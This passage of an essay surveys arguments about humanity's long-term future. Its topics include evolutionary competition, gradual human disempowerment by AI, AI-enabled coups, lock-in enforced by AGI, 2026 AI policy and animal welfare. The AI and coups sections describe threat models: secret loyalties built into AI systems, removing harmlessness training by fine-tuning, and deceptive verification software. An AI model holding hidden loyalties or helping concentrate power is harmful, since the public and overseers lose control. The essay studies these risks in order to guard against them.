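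For the pessimists, the uncertainty about consciousness matters most. If competition eliminates consciousness, the future may be worth nothing on most views, even if it is full of activity. If competition preserves consciousness but produces minds that work out of fear, the future could be worse than extinction. The models of growth and selection can't show which outcome is more likely, because they predict how fast the winners grow but not what the winners experience, if anything.

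### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

In a later essay on the space frontier, Hanson (2008) wrote that the character of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". Assadi develops this into three conditions, any one of which might let people choose their future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. He discusses the arguments for and against each condition but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

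A world government could ban practices that help people compete but make the world worse. No state has ever ruled the world, but political units have grown over time from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, which might suggest that a single state comes next. One could form by agreement, or through conquest if a country suddenly grew much faster than its rivals. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems a little high, because a country that outgrew everyone else by the same factor as Britain did would end up with about 75%, though that might still be enough to conquer the rest.

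*What is a singleton?* (Bostrom 2006) defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the top level, such as a government. A singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers can't, but Bostrom stresses that it could be good, bad or neutral. It would also have to last, and Assadi points out that even a world government that survived for a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If it then broke up, competition could start again.

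Independent actors can sometimes coordinate without a government over them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving one spot each day. They monitored each other and needed no outside authority. Countries have also restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements between hostile states are harder, even when everyone is rational. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid the fighting, but the stronger country might use its gains to demand the rest, so the weaker one needs a promise its rival can't break. States could deposit large sums that they lose if they cheat, or build robots together that enforce the treaty, but building things with an enemy is risky. In a 2015 programming contest,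 entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it as a real warhead. Assadi thinks AI may make it much easier to keep promises, but he sees no good reason to be extremely confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

He also considers it unclear whether defence will have the advantage. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them, and a few still live that way. Isolation could protect societies similarly in tens of billions of years, once the expansion of the universe has cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Until then, societies would have to stay competitive and might have to give up a lot.

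Assadi combines the conditions into a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each condition has an even chance of failing, the minimum is 12.5%. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility altogether requires very confident beliefs about the future. But someone who gives each condition a four-in-five chance of being met gets a minimum of only 0.8%, without being especially sure of any of them. The failures are probably correlated, though, since a world too divided to form a government may also be bad at keeping treaties. With chances of failure of 70%, 80% and 50%, the minimum is 28%.

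The formula gives a true minimum only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail. Shulman's argument and *Space races* both give reasons to doubt that, because the reachable galaxies may run out before selection has had enough generations, and digital minds can copy their values almost without error. The probability could also be much higher than the minimum, because a world government might collapse before acting or might let the competition continue. Assadi warns that trying to prevent an evolutionary future might fail or create serious risks of its own, since an institution strong enough to hold back every competitor on Earth and beyond would itself be very hard to remove.

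## Arguments from politics and economics: would people keep control, and could mistakes become permanent?

Selection among star systems would take a very long time. People could lose control much sooner and closer to home, through ordinary decisions about what to hand over to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

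1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these institutions useful partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will be better at collecting the rewards.
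5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so when one stops serving people, the others may follow.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The outcome that matters here is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People stay comfortable, and may get much richer, but lose their say in where the economy and the state are heading. If the last step ended in extinction instead, AI would not have gone well.

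The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States have needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it tended to die out with them.

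Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to appreciate how much this dependence matters because we have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has direct evidence of what happens when it ends.

They do explain why people might end it anyway. A company that has humans check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employers have to pay human workers a minimum wage and contribute to their social security, but have no such obligations to AI systems. Students and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes people less useful even before AI has those skills. Governments will worry about falling behind other governments.

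### From wages to taxes to political voice

Suppose a country has an annual income of 100 units, with workers earning 60 and owners of capital earning 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the workers' share of income from 60% to 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
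| Tax on wages | 18 | 15 |
| Tax on capital income | 8 | 190 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 7% |

Total wages have fallen only slightly, and the government has almost eight times as much money as before. If it hands out half its revenue as a basic income, people receive 102.5 units on top of 35 in after-tax wages, for a total of more than three times the 42 they used to take home.

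But the government used to get most of its money from workers. Now it could manage without them, so a tax strike would be a nuisance rather than bankrupt it. People also get most of their income from a payment that the government can cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the state just as the state has less reason to listen to them.

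Their evidence is the "rentier state", a country whose government is funded mainly by oil or a similar source of income. Such governments can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that democracies collapse when governments start getting their money from sources other than taxes, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, is still one.

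The political influence of pensioners is another reason for hope. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments in rich democracies are careful not to upset them, because they vote. But pensioners also have the support of today's workers, who expect to become pensioners and want the arrangement to last. A population in which almost nobody works would have no such allies. It would have only its votes, which would count only as long as the people able to use force respected them.

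AI makes the biggest difference in the use of force. A government can't push its police and soldiers too far, because they may refuse orders or let someone else take over. Citizens can also riot or revolt as a last resort. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could predict unrest and stop it early, without asking anyone to shoot at their neighbours.

### Could one institution rescue another?

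Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to rely on the state to control companies, or on culture to control the state, because influence between institutions can run in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape regulation and public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can do the same, and each success gives them more money to spend on influence.

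Some obvious remedies create new weaknesses. If AI companions and AI-written propaganda distort what people believe, a government could regulate both, but then it would have a great deal of power over what citizens read and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever distorts their beliefs.

People could also lose influence over culture even as human art and literature flourish, if the main cultural exchanges take place between AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

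If you ask an aligned AI whether a new law would leave you with less influence in ten years, it should tell you. Such warnings would help a lot if people were losing control out of ignorance, but less if they were losing it through competition. A company director may know that full automation will eventually weaken everyone, including shareholders, but would still lose customers this year by holding back.

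A more promising option is for advisers to help the directors negotiate a binding agreement. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue AI systems generate. But such rules reduce the benefits of AI, and the more they reduce them, the more a company or country gains by evading the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules like these to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

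Kulveit and colleagues don't fully address how the argument changes if all AI is aligned. An aligned system works for someone, so when AI replaces a company's staff, the staff lose their influence but the owners don't obviously lose theirs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the work may be too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee, and that the systems' combined effect can drift away from what people want even when each one follows its instructions. For example, a pension fund's AI might invest in companies whose AI managers buy from AI suppliers. The pensioners asked only for a good return, and no one is directing this economy even though people formally own all of it.

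Those pensioners may be inattentive rather than powerless. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegating decisions doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it. A test of disempowerment, then, is whether people could still change course if they wanted to, and how hard that would be.

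If AI is aligned, it is therefore fairly easy to see how most people could lose influence, but harder to see how everyone could, because someone has to give the AI instructions, though that may be a very small number of people.

### Why obedience can be dangerous

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may take over, but even if AGI is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to take over themselves. Anyone who thinks a rogue AGI could overpower humanity should also think a person with an obedient one could.

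Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that whether alignment makes misuse more likely depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that pursues only one group's goals gives no weight to anyone outside that group, so there is no limit to how badly it might treat them. The problem would disappear if the group included every being whose interests matter morally, so alignment doesn't have to make misuse more likely. But they think many current techniques probably do, because those techniques can align an AI with almost any group.

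Developers usually make models helpful and harmless by having people rate their answers and training them to produce the kind people prefer. Helpfulness makes a model more useful to a criminal or a tyrant. Harmlessness is supposed to offset this, but a small amount of further training can remove it, and the developers can do this whenever they like. Another technique, representation engineering, changes patterns inside a model to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. Anyone with access to those patterns can also change them to make the model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

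An AI's loyalty can also be more or less flexible. An AI that a general trains to share his current goals may become an obstacle if those goals change. An AI trained to do whatever he wants at any given time would follow him through every stage of a long plan to seize power. The second AI is more dangerous in his hands because it is better aligned with him.

Tyrants have always needed help from people who might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but the commandos they ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. People inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later buys and trusts. Or a few officials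 or executives could keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them to plan better than everyone else. Any of these could happen in an established democracy.

One response is to give AI systems a conscience, so that they refuse to take part in a coup. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, thinks this will fail. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he worries about AI tax inspectors that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents, but he also doesn't want an AI that leaks classified documents whenever it disapproves of something. A model inside a secure facility can't go home and talk to a neighbour or read the news, so it will often lack the information to tell whether it is helping with a power grab. Armies will also insist on systems that follow predictable rules.

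Barak would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents, and because its operators can erase its memory afterwards, it could be shown secrets that no human inspector is allowed to see. He also wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models. This seems more workable than relying on AIs to act heroically, but a monitor is only as independent as whoever controls it, so a leader who had already captured the courts would control their AI too.

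The remedies for the two dangers also conflict. Spreading powerful AI widely makes a coup harder, but it leaves many competitors, each with reasons to hand more decisions to AI than its rivals do. Restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would make it easier to slow this handover, but would also put them in a position to rule. Barak thinks neither extreme will work, and worries more about restrictions broader than the evidence justifies.

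### How a mistake could last

Losing control for fifty years would be bad for the people alive at the time but would hardly matter to a civilisation that lasts for millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, argues against the common view that the effects of everything we do now, short of going extinct, will eventually fade.

MacAskill first argues that preventing human extinction mostly affects which civilisation exists in the future, rather than whether one does. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Preventing AI takeover also mostly affects which civilisation exists, since the AI would probably build its own. So anyone who thinks takeover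 would make the distant future worse already believes that an event this century can have a lasting effect on how good civilisation is.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines the strongest version of this effect. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if people could reasonably be unsure of its long-run outcome before then, and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The feature can still change. If either the United States or China were about to dominate the world, the winner's government might change many times after its victory, but fewer futures would be likely than before.

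They also explain how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to care about enforcing it, then make every police and military robot answer to that AGI. The robots would stop anyone from building rivals. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places, in case of accidents, and would regularly load the original to check that its successors hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

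Perfect copying prevents forgetting, but it doesn't settle how a rule should apply to things its writers never imagined. A perfect copy of James Madison's mind would need a long briefing before ruling on digital minds, and the people who briefed him would have some influence over his answer. Even so, this would change how rules are applied much less than replacing every judge once a generation.

Death has been an even greater source of change. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who choose to die could still make their values permanent by designing their successors. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably adore their leader, because somebody would have designed them to, and a ruler who knows that nobody will ever rebel has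 no need for surveillance. A well-meaning democracy could also make its values permanent by accident, if parents and companies made sure every new mind shared the moral beliefs of the day.

People may also be able to edit their own minds. A believer could choose never to doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. One reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the power to redesign minds would make the world less stable. That could be true at first, while people are trying many kinds of mind. But some changes would be hard to undo, and those would tend to accumulate, since a mind that wants to keep its present values would refuse further changes to them.

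### Regimes that looked permanent

The obvious objection is that many rulers expected to last forever and didn't. Empires, official religions and one-party states have all looked permanent to the people living under them. MacAskill answers that history could still settle into one lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but comes to rest in one slot.

The comparison shows only that past change doesn't rule out future stability. His better argument is that each of the technologies above removes one or more of the reasons regimes have fallen: the ruler died, the heirs wanted something else, the army changed sides, a new technology helped the regime's enemies, a harvest failed, or another country invaded. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, new inventions will stop upsetting the balance of power. Better forecasting would mean fewer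 blunders and fewer surprises from nature, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

A regime wouldn't need all this on its first day. MacAskill imagines a government that can hold on for ten years, uses them to make itself safe for another twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 20% chance of falling in the first period, and halves that risk in each later one. The chance that it never falls is

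0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

If the risk stayed at 20% per period, the government would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten periods, and in the long run it would certainly fall. So the result depends on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk for as long as they rule. To have even odds of lasting a billion years, a regime would have to keep its average risk to about one in 1.4 billion each year. Nobody has experience building anything that reliable, let alone a government, and some of the threats to it would come from people as well advised as the rulers.

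In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and he calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Lock-in can also preserve good things. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have shaped the distant future, if the United States leads the way to superintelligence and AGI then enforces recognisably liberal principles. Two countries could rule out war with each other by signing a treaty that neither can break. People with decent values also have a respectable motive for making those values permanent, since otherwise they risk a fascist takeover later, but fascists can use the same reasoning to entrench their own values.

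### First claims on the stars

Space settlement could produce lock-in without anyone planning it. If defenders have the advantage in space, the first settlers can keep what they claim. Owners might later trade or give away some star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original claims.

MacAskill also considers an auction as an alternative to first come, first served, but it would favour whoever was richest at the time. In the invented economy above, where 95% of income goes to capital, an auction would turn a temporary inequality into one that lasts longer than the Earth. A committee could choose a fairer principle, but a bad choice would last just as long.

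The owners wouldn't have to know what they wanted before launching a probe. It could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build factories, then a radio telescope to receive further instructions. This would leave time to reflect before building anything more, but only those who had sent probes would have a say.

An international agreement before the first launch could prevent much of this. Governments could divide distant systems equally, hold them in trust, or ban claims until a later date. They would give up little by agreeing now, because nobody is using the stars and nobody knows who will be able to reach them first. Once one country is clearly ahead, it will have more to give up.

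### What lock-in this century would require

Mistakes could become permanent only if several things were true together. AI would have to be able to do all the work of governing and defending a territory, so that rulers didn't depend on people who might refuse. Engineers would have to understand AI well enough to confirm that its goals hadn't changed. One group would have to dominate the world, or several would have to be so secure that none could conquer another. Somebody in power would have to want permanence and act before losing that power.

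MacAskill thinks the last condition is easy to meet. Rulers have killed huge numbers of people to protect a set of beliefs, from the crusade against the Cathars in the 13th century to the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot. Rulers who expect to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to hold on to power.

He considers the technical conditions likely too. When he published the essay in August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive technological and industrial growth. He expects one country or alliance to dominate, mainly because a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of everyone else if growth keeps accelerating.

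His overall estimate is more modest than these arguments might suggest. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. That is enough to make the next few decades extremely important, but he thinks most of the uncertainty will remain in 2100.

### Could people protect themselves in time?

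People who lose their wages could live on income from capital instead. A government could give every citizen shares in the AI companies, or in a national fund, while workers still have bargaining power. Unlike a basic income, shares wouldn't depend on each year's budget.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the valuable property when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is less discouraging than they suggest, because many aristocrats remained very comfortable while their influence declined. People who want only a good life could accept a similar fate, but it isn't good enough for anyone who wants the public to have a say in what happens to the galaxies. Shares also have value only while courts and police enforce property rights, so the owners would still rely on the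 state.

That makes it important to act early, and Barak is optimistic that voters will. He thinks a "permanent underclass" can't last in a country that stays democratic. Neither main American party has many principled believers in unrestricted markets, and dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite their voters. If most people suffer economically, governments will have to respond.

This reply is weakest on timing. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which automation first raises wages because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If the real economy behaves like this, voters will be doing well for most of the period when they could most easily protect themselves. They would need to act on a forecast, which electorates rarely do.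 But they may act before their wages fall, since many already dislike AI for other reasons.

### Is anyone steering in 2026?

The past year offers a rough check on whether people can coordinate before they are forced to. In July 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the list later grew to 1,171. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

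It is encouraging that so many insiders want a way to slow AI development, but as they acknowledge, the world doesn't yet have the technical and political tools to do it.

The heads of two leading companies went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. One speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop the most advanced AI first. His company, Anthropic, has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

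Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, come closer to these worries in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve. They accept that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond human understanding. This is a change from Altman's 2025 essay, in which solving alignment was the first step and abundance for everybody came next.

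These proposals are evidence that some people will try to steer AI, but they mostly concern the speed of progress. Slower progress would give voters and courts more time to react, but it wouldn't decide who owns the AI, what replaces taxes on wages, or how to divide up space. The proposals also come from people who run AI companies. Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is writing rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception to his call for regulation outside Anthropic.

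AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Voters made clear in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI, and the Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses in January 2027. Their time in control will be a fair test of Barak's claim that democracies respond, although Trump could veto whatever they pass.

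The executive branch has acted without a new law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June executive order that set up voluntary government testing before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI then limited the release of a model at the government's request. So a government can stop a leading AI company within days, which is good evidence against the view that competition has already made AI development impossible to steer. But a few officials improvised these interventions under rules that the public can't read, so they are less reassuring to people who worry about small groups controlling AI.

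## The historical record: has the world been getting better?

Nobody has seen a society run by AI or a race to settle other galaxies, so arguments about them rely heavily on theory. But people have been getting richer and more powerful for about two centuries, and how they have used that power is some evidence of how they would use more. Optimists point to how much human life has improved. Pessimists accept most of this but ask how animals have fared.

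### Two centuries of human progress

Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, and more than doubled in every region. For most of history, about half of all newborns died before they turned 15. Our World in Data's *Child and Infant Mortality* puts the share at about a quarter in 1950 and 4% in 2020. Mahler (2026) estimates in *Extreme Poverty* that the share of people in extreme poverty, living on less than the equivalent of $3 a day, fell from around 60% in 1950 to about 10% now.

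Laws also changed. Slavery was legal across much of the world in 1800, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. In 1893, New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections on the same terms as men. Women can now vote almost everywhere that holds elections.

Several of these trends have recently slowed or reversed. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* reports that life expectancy is still slightly below its 2019 level because of the pandemic. Child deaths have more than halved since 2000, but 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) finds that the decline has slowed since 2015. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, but the World Bank's *Poverty* says that progress has stalled. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*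 estimates that 49.6 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021, 10 million more than five years earlier.

Democracy has declined most. The level of democracy experienced by the average person is back to where it was in 1978, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), and autocracies now outnumber democracies by 92 to 87. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India accounts for 1.4 billion of the people who lost them, so the size of the fall depends a lot on how researchers classify India. Still, the past ten years are evidence against the view that history tends steadily towards liberal democracy.

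It is also unclear how much happier people have become. Anthis (2022) points out in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that Americans' reported happiness has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the pandemic. This is a good reason to doubt that wealth alone will make people blissful, but it doesn't justify dismissing the rest of the record. Parents no longer bury half their children, which is an enormous gain even if it doesn't show up in happiness surveys.

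### The animals people eat

Industrial animal farming barely existed in 1900. In 2024, people killed 87.9 billion land animals for food, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on UN data. That is nearly eleven for each person alive, and the total grew more than twice as fast that year as the human population. The total has risen continuously for sixty years, and it leaves out animals such as the male chicks that the egg industry kills, as Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes.

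Most of these animals are chickens. Ducks come second, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle together. A cow provides as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so someone who switches from beef to chicken for the sake of the climate may be responsible for many more animals.

About 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, or 94% of all farmed animals if fish are included, according to estimates reported by the food news site Green Queen. A typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks in a crowded shed. Because of selective breeding, it grows so quickly that it may have trouble walking.

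The numbers for fish are larger and much less certain, because governments record the weight of fish instead of counting them. Fish farms killed about 130 billion fish in 2022 (range 86 to 180 billion), according to Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, found that the number killed on farms rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, estimate that fishing boats caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. The moral question for farmed fish includes both how they lived and how they died, but for wild fish it is mostly how they died, because they lived freely until they were caught.

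Hardly anyone wanted factory farming for its own sake. People wanted cheap meat, farmers competed to supply it, and the animals had no say. Pessimists fear something similar for digital minds. Factory farming also developed during the two centuries that optimists cite, in many of the countries with the best records on human rights.

### Adding people and animals together

Someone who wants to know whether the world as a whole has been getting better has to put people and animals on one scale. One rough attempt to do so, for the years 1961 to 2021, uses the formula

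total welfare = sum over species of (number alive × welfare range × average welfare level).

An animal's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states it can experience, with a human's range set at 1. A species' average welfare level runs from −1, the worst life possible for that species, to 1, the best.

The ranges come mostly from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that estimated them from the animals' behaviour and biology. A chicken's range is 0.332, a pig's 0.515, a carp's 0.089, a salmon's 0.056 and a shrimp's 0.031. The welfare levels involve more guesswork. Humans rise from 0.4 in 1961 to 0.6 in 2021, while chickens stay at −0.5, most fish at −0.44 and cattle at −0.2. On these numbers, total welfare was positive and fairly stable for about twenty years, then fell below zero and declined at an increasing rate. The main reason is that chickens multiplied much faster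 than people. In 1961 there were less than a billion more chickens than people, but by 2021 there were more than four chickens for every person.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the total depends heavily on the weight given to a chicken. Take 8 billion people with a welfare level of 0.6 and 32 billion chickens with a level of −0.5. The people contribute 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 billion units, and the chickens contribute −16 billion units multiplied by the weight of one chicken. The last two columns add 73 billion and 180 billion farmed fish, the low and high ends of Fishcount's earlier estimate of the number alive at any time. Each fish has a welfare range of 0.056 and a welfare level of −0.44.

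| Weight on a chicken | People and chickens | With 73 billion fish | With 180 billion fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.2 | −13.0 | −15.6 |
| 0.332 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −4.9 |
| 0.1 | +3.2 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.0025 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

If only people and chickens are counted, the total becomes negative at weights above 0.3, and Rethink Priorities' figure is barely above that. Including 73 billion fish lowers the threshold to about 0.19.

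People disagree about the weight by far more than that. The figure of 0.0025 comes from comparing neuron counts, since a chicken has about 200 million neurons and a human more than 80 billion. MacAskill used neurons this way in an earlier book and found that humans outweigh all farmed animals by about thirty to one. Critics reply that nobody has shown that suffering increases in proportion to the number of neurons. In a survey of Belgian adults, most thought a bird could feel as much as a human, which corresponds to the top row of the table. Yet most people would probably also choose an extra year of good life for one person over an extra year for four chickens. These opinions aren't strictly inconsistent, because you can think that a chicken suffers as much as you do and still care more about people. But only the first opinion is about how much welfare there is.

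Other assumptions matter just as much. Rethink Priorities' ranges assume hedonism, and its researchers suggest that counting things like knowledge and friendship might triple the difference between humans and animals. Tripling the human contribution would make the total positive in every row but the first. The estimate also leaves out wild animals, which vastly outnumber farmed ones. Farming destroys wild animals' habitats, which would be a benefit if their lives are mostly bad and a further loss if they are mostly good.

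Nobody knows whether total welfare is above or below zero. This kind of sum can show at most that a negative total isn't far-fetched, even without an extreme view of chickens. But if farmed animals matter and their lives are bad, their contribution to the total seems to have become much worse since 1961. An optimist who cites rising life expectancy as evidence that the world is improving is assuming that the harm to chickens doesn't outweigh the gains to humans.

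### Wrongs that nobody noticed

Someone who thinks chickens don't matter may still worry about what else people have overlooked. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that affects a huge number of people and involves much of society.

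Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society did things we now consider monstrous, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans crucified people and kept slaves, but considered themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. That was progress, but they didn't know how much further there was to go, and we are in the same position. Williams thinks it would be strange if ours were the first generation to get everything right. The first generation without serious moral errors will probably have parents who had hardly any, whereas his own parents had lived under racial segregation.

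His second argument doesn't rely on history. Suppose you are 95% sure that each of fifteen independent practices isn't catastrophically wrong. The chance that you are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. Prisons, foreign aid, abortion and the treatment of animals could all be on the list, as could something nobody has thought of yet.

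Some of the possible errors also lie in opposite directions, which makes them harder to avoid. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, Americans permit about a million killings a year. If moral worth depends on consciousness, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is comparable to killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, about a million American women a year may be upending their lives to continue accidental pregnancies because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should.

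The 46% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Someone who is 99% sure about each practice, rather than 95%, gets 86%. The fifteen doubts are also unlikely to be independent, since a person who is wrong about what gives a being moral standing could be wrong about several practices for that reason. If the person is either right about all fifteen or wrong about all fifteen, the chance of being right about everything is still 95%. Williams replies that a full list would be much longer than fifteen and that many items deserve more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The higher chance seems right for factory farming at least, but some of his other examples are weaker, such as the 800,000 American couples who break solemn promises each year by divorcing.

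This matters for common-sense utopia, which keeps roughly today's values. Williams asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed, and argues that a catastrophe would probably still be taking place. If so, making today's values permanent would perpetuate the catastrophe. He wants societies to treat moral enquiry as urgent, and to save resources and stay flexible so they can change course quickly when they discover what they have been doing wrong.

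His inductive argument can also support optimism. We know that every past society was badly wrong about something because later generations recognised the catastrophes and, in many cases, stopped them. Such correction requires people who can still change their minds and institutions that let them act on their new views.

### Who won their rights, and how

Whether the corrections will continue depends on what caused them. In many cases the victims forced the change. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their masters, and a large uprising in Jamaica began less than two years before the British parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Workers went on strike, and women organised, marched and went to prison for the vote. Governments that needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers had practical reasons to give way.

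Anthis makes a similar point about incentives, noting that extending human rights can also increase the supply of labour. If moral progress happened mostly because it was economically useful, it may stop when it no longer is. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem once states and companies no longer need people. Even groups that have already won their rights might then lose them.

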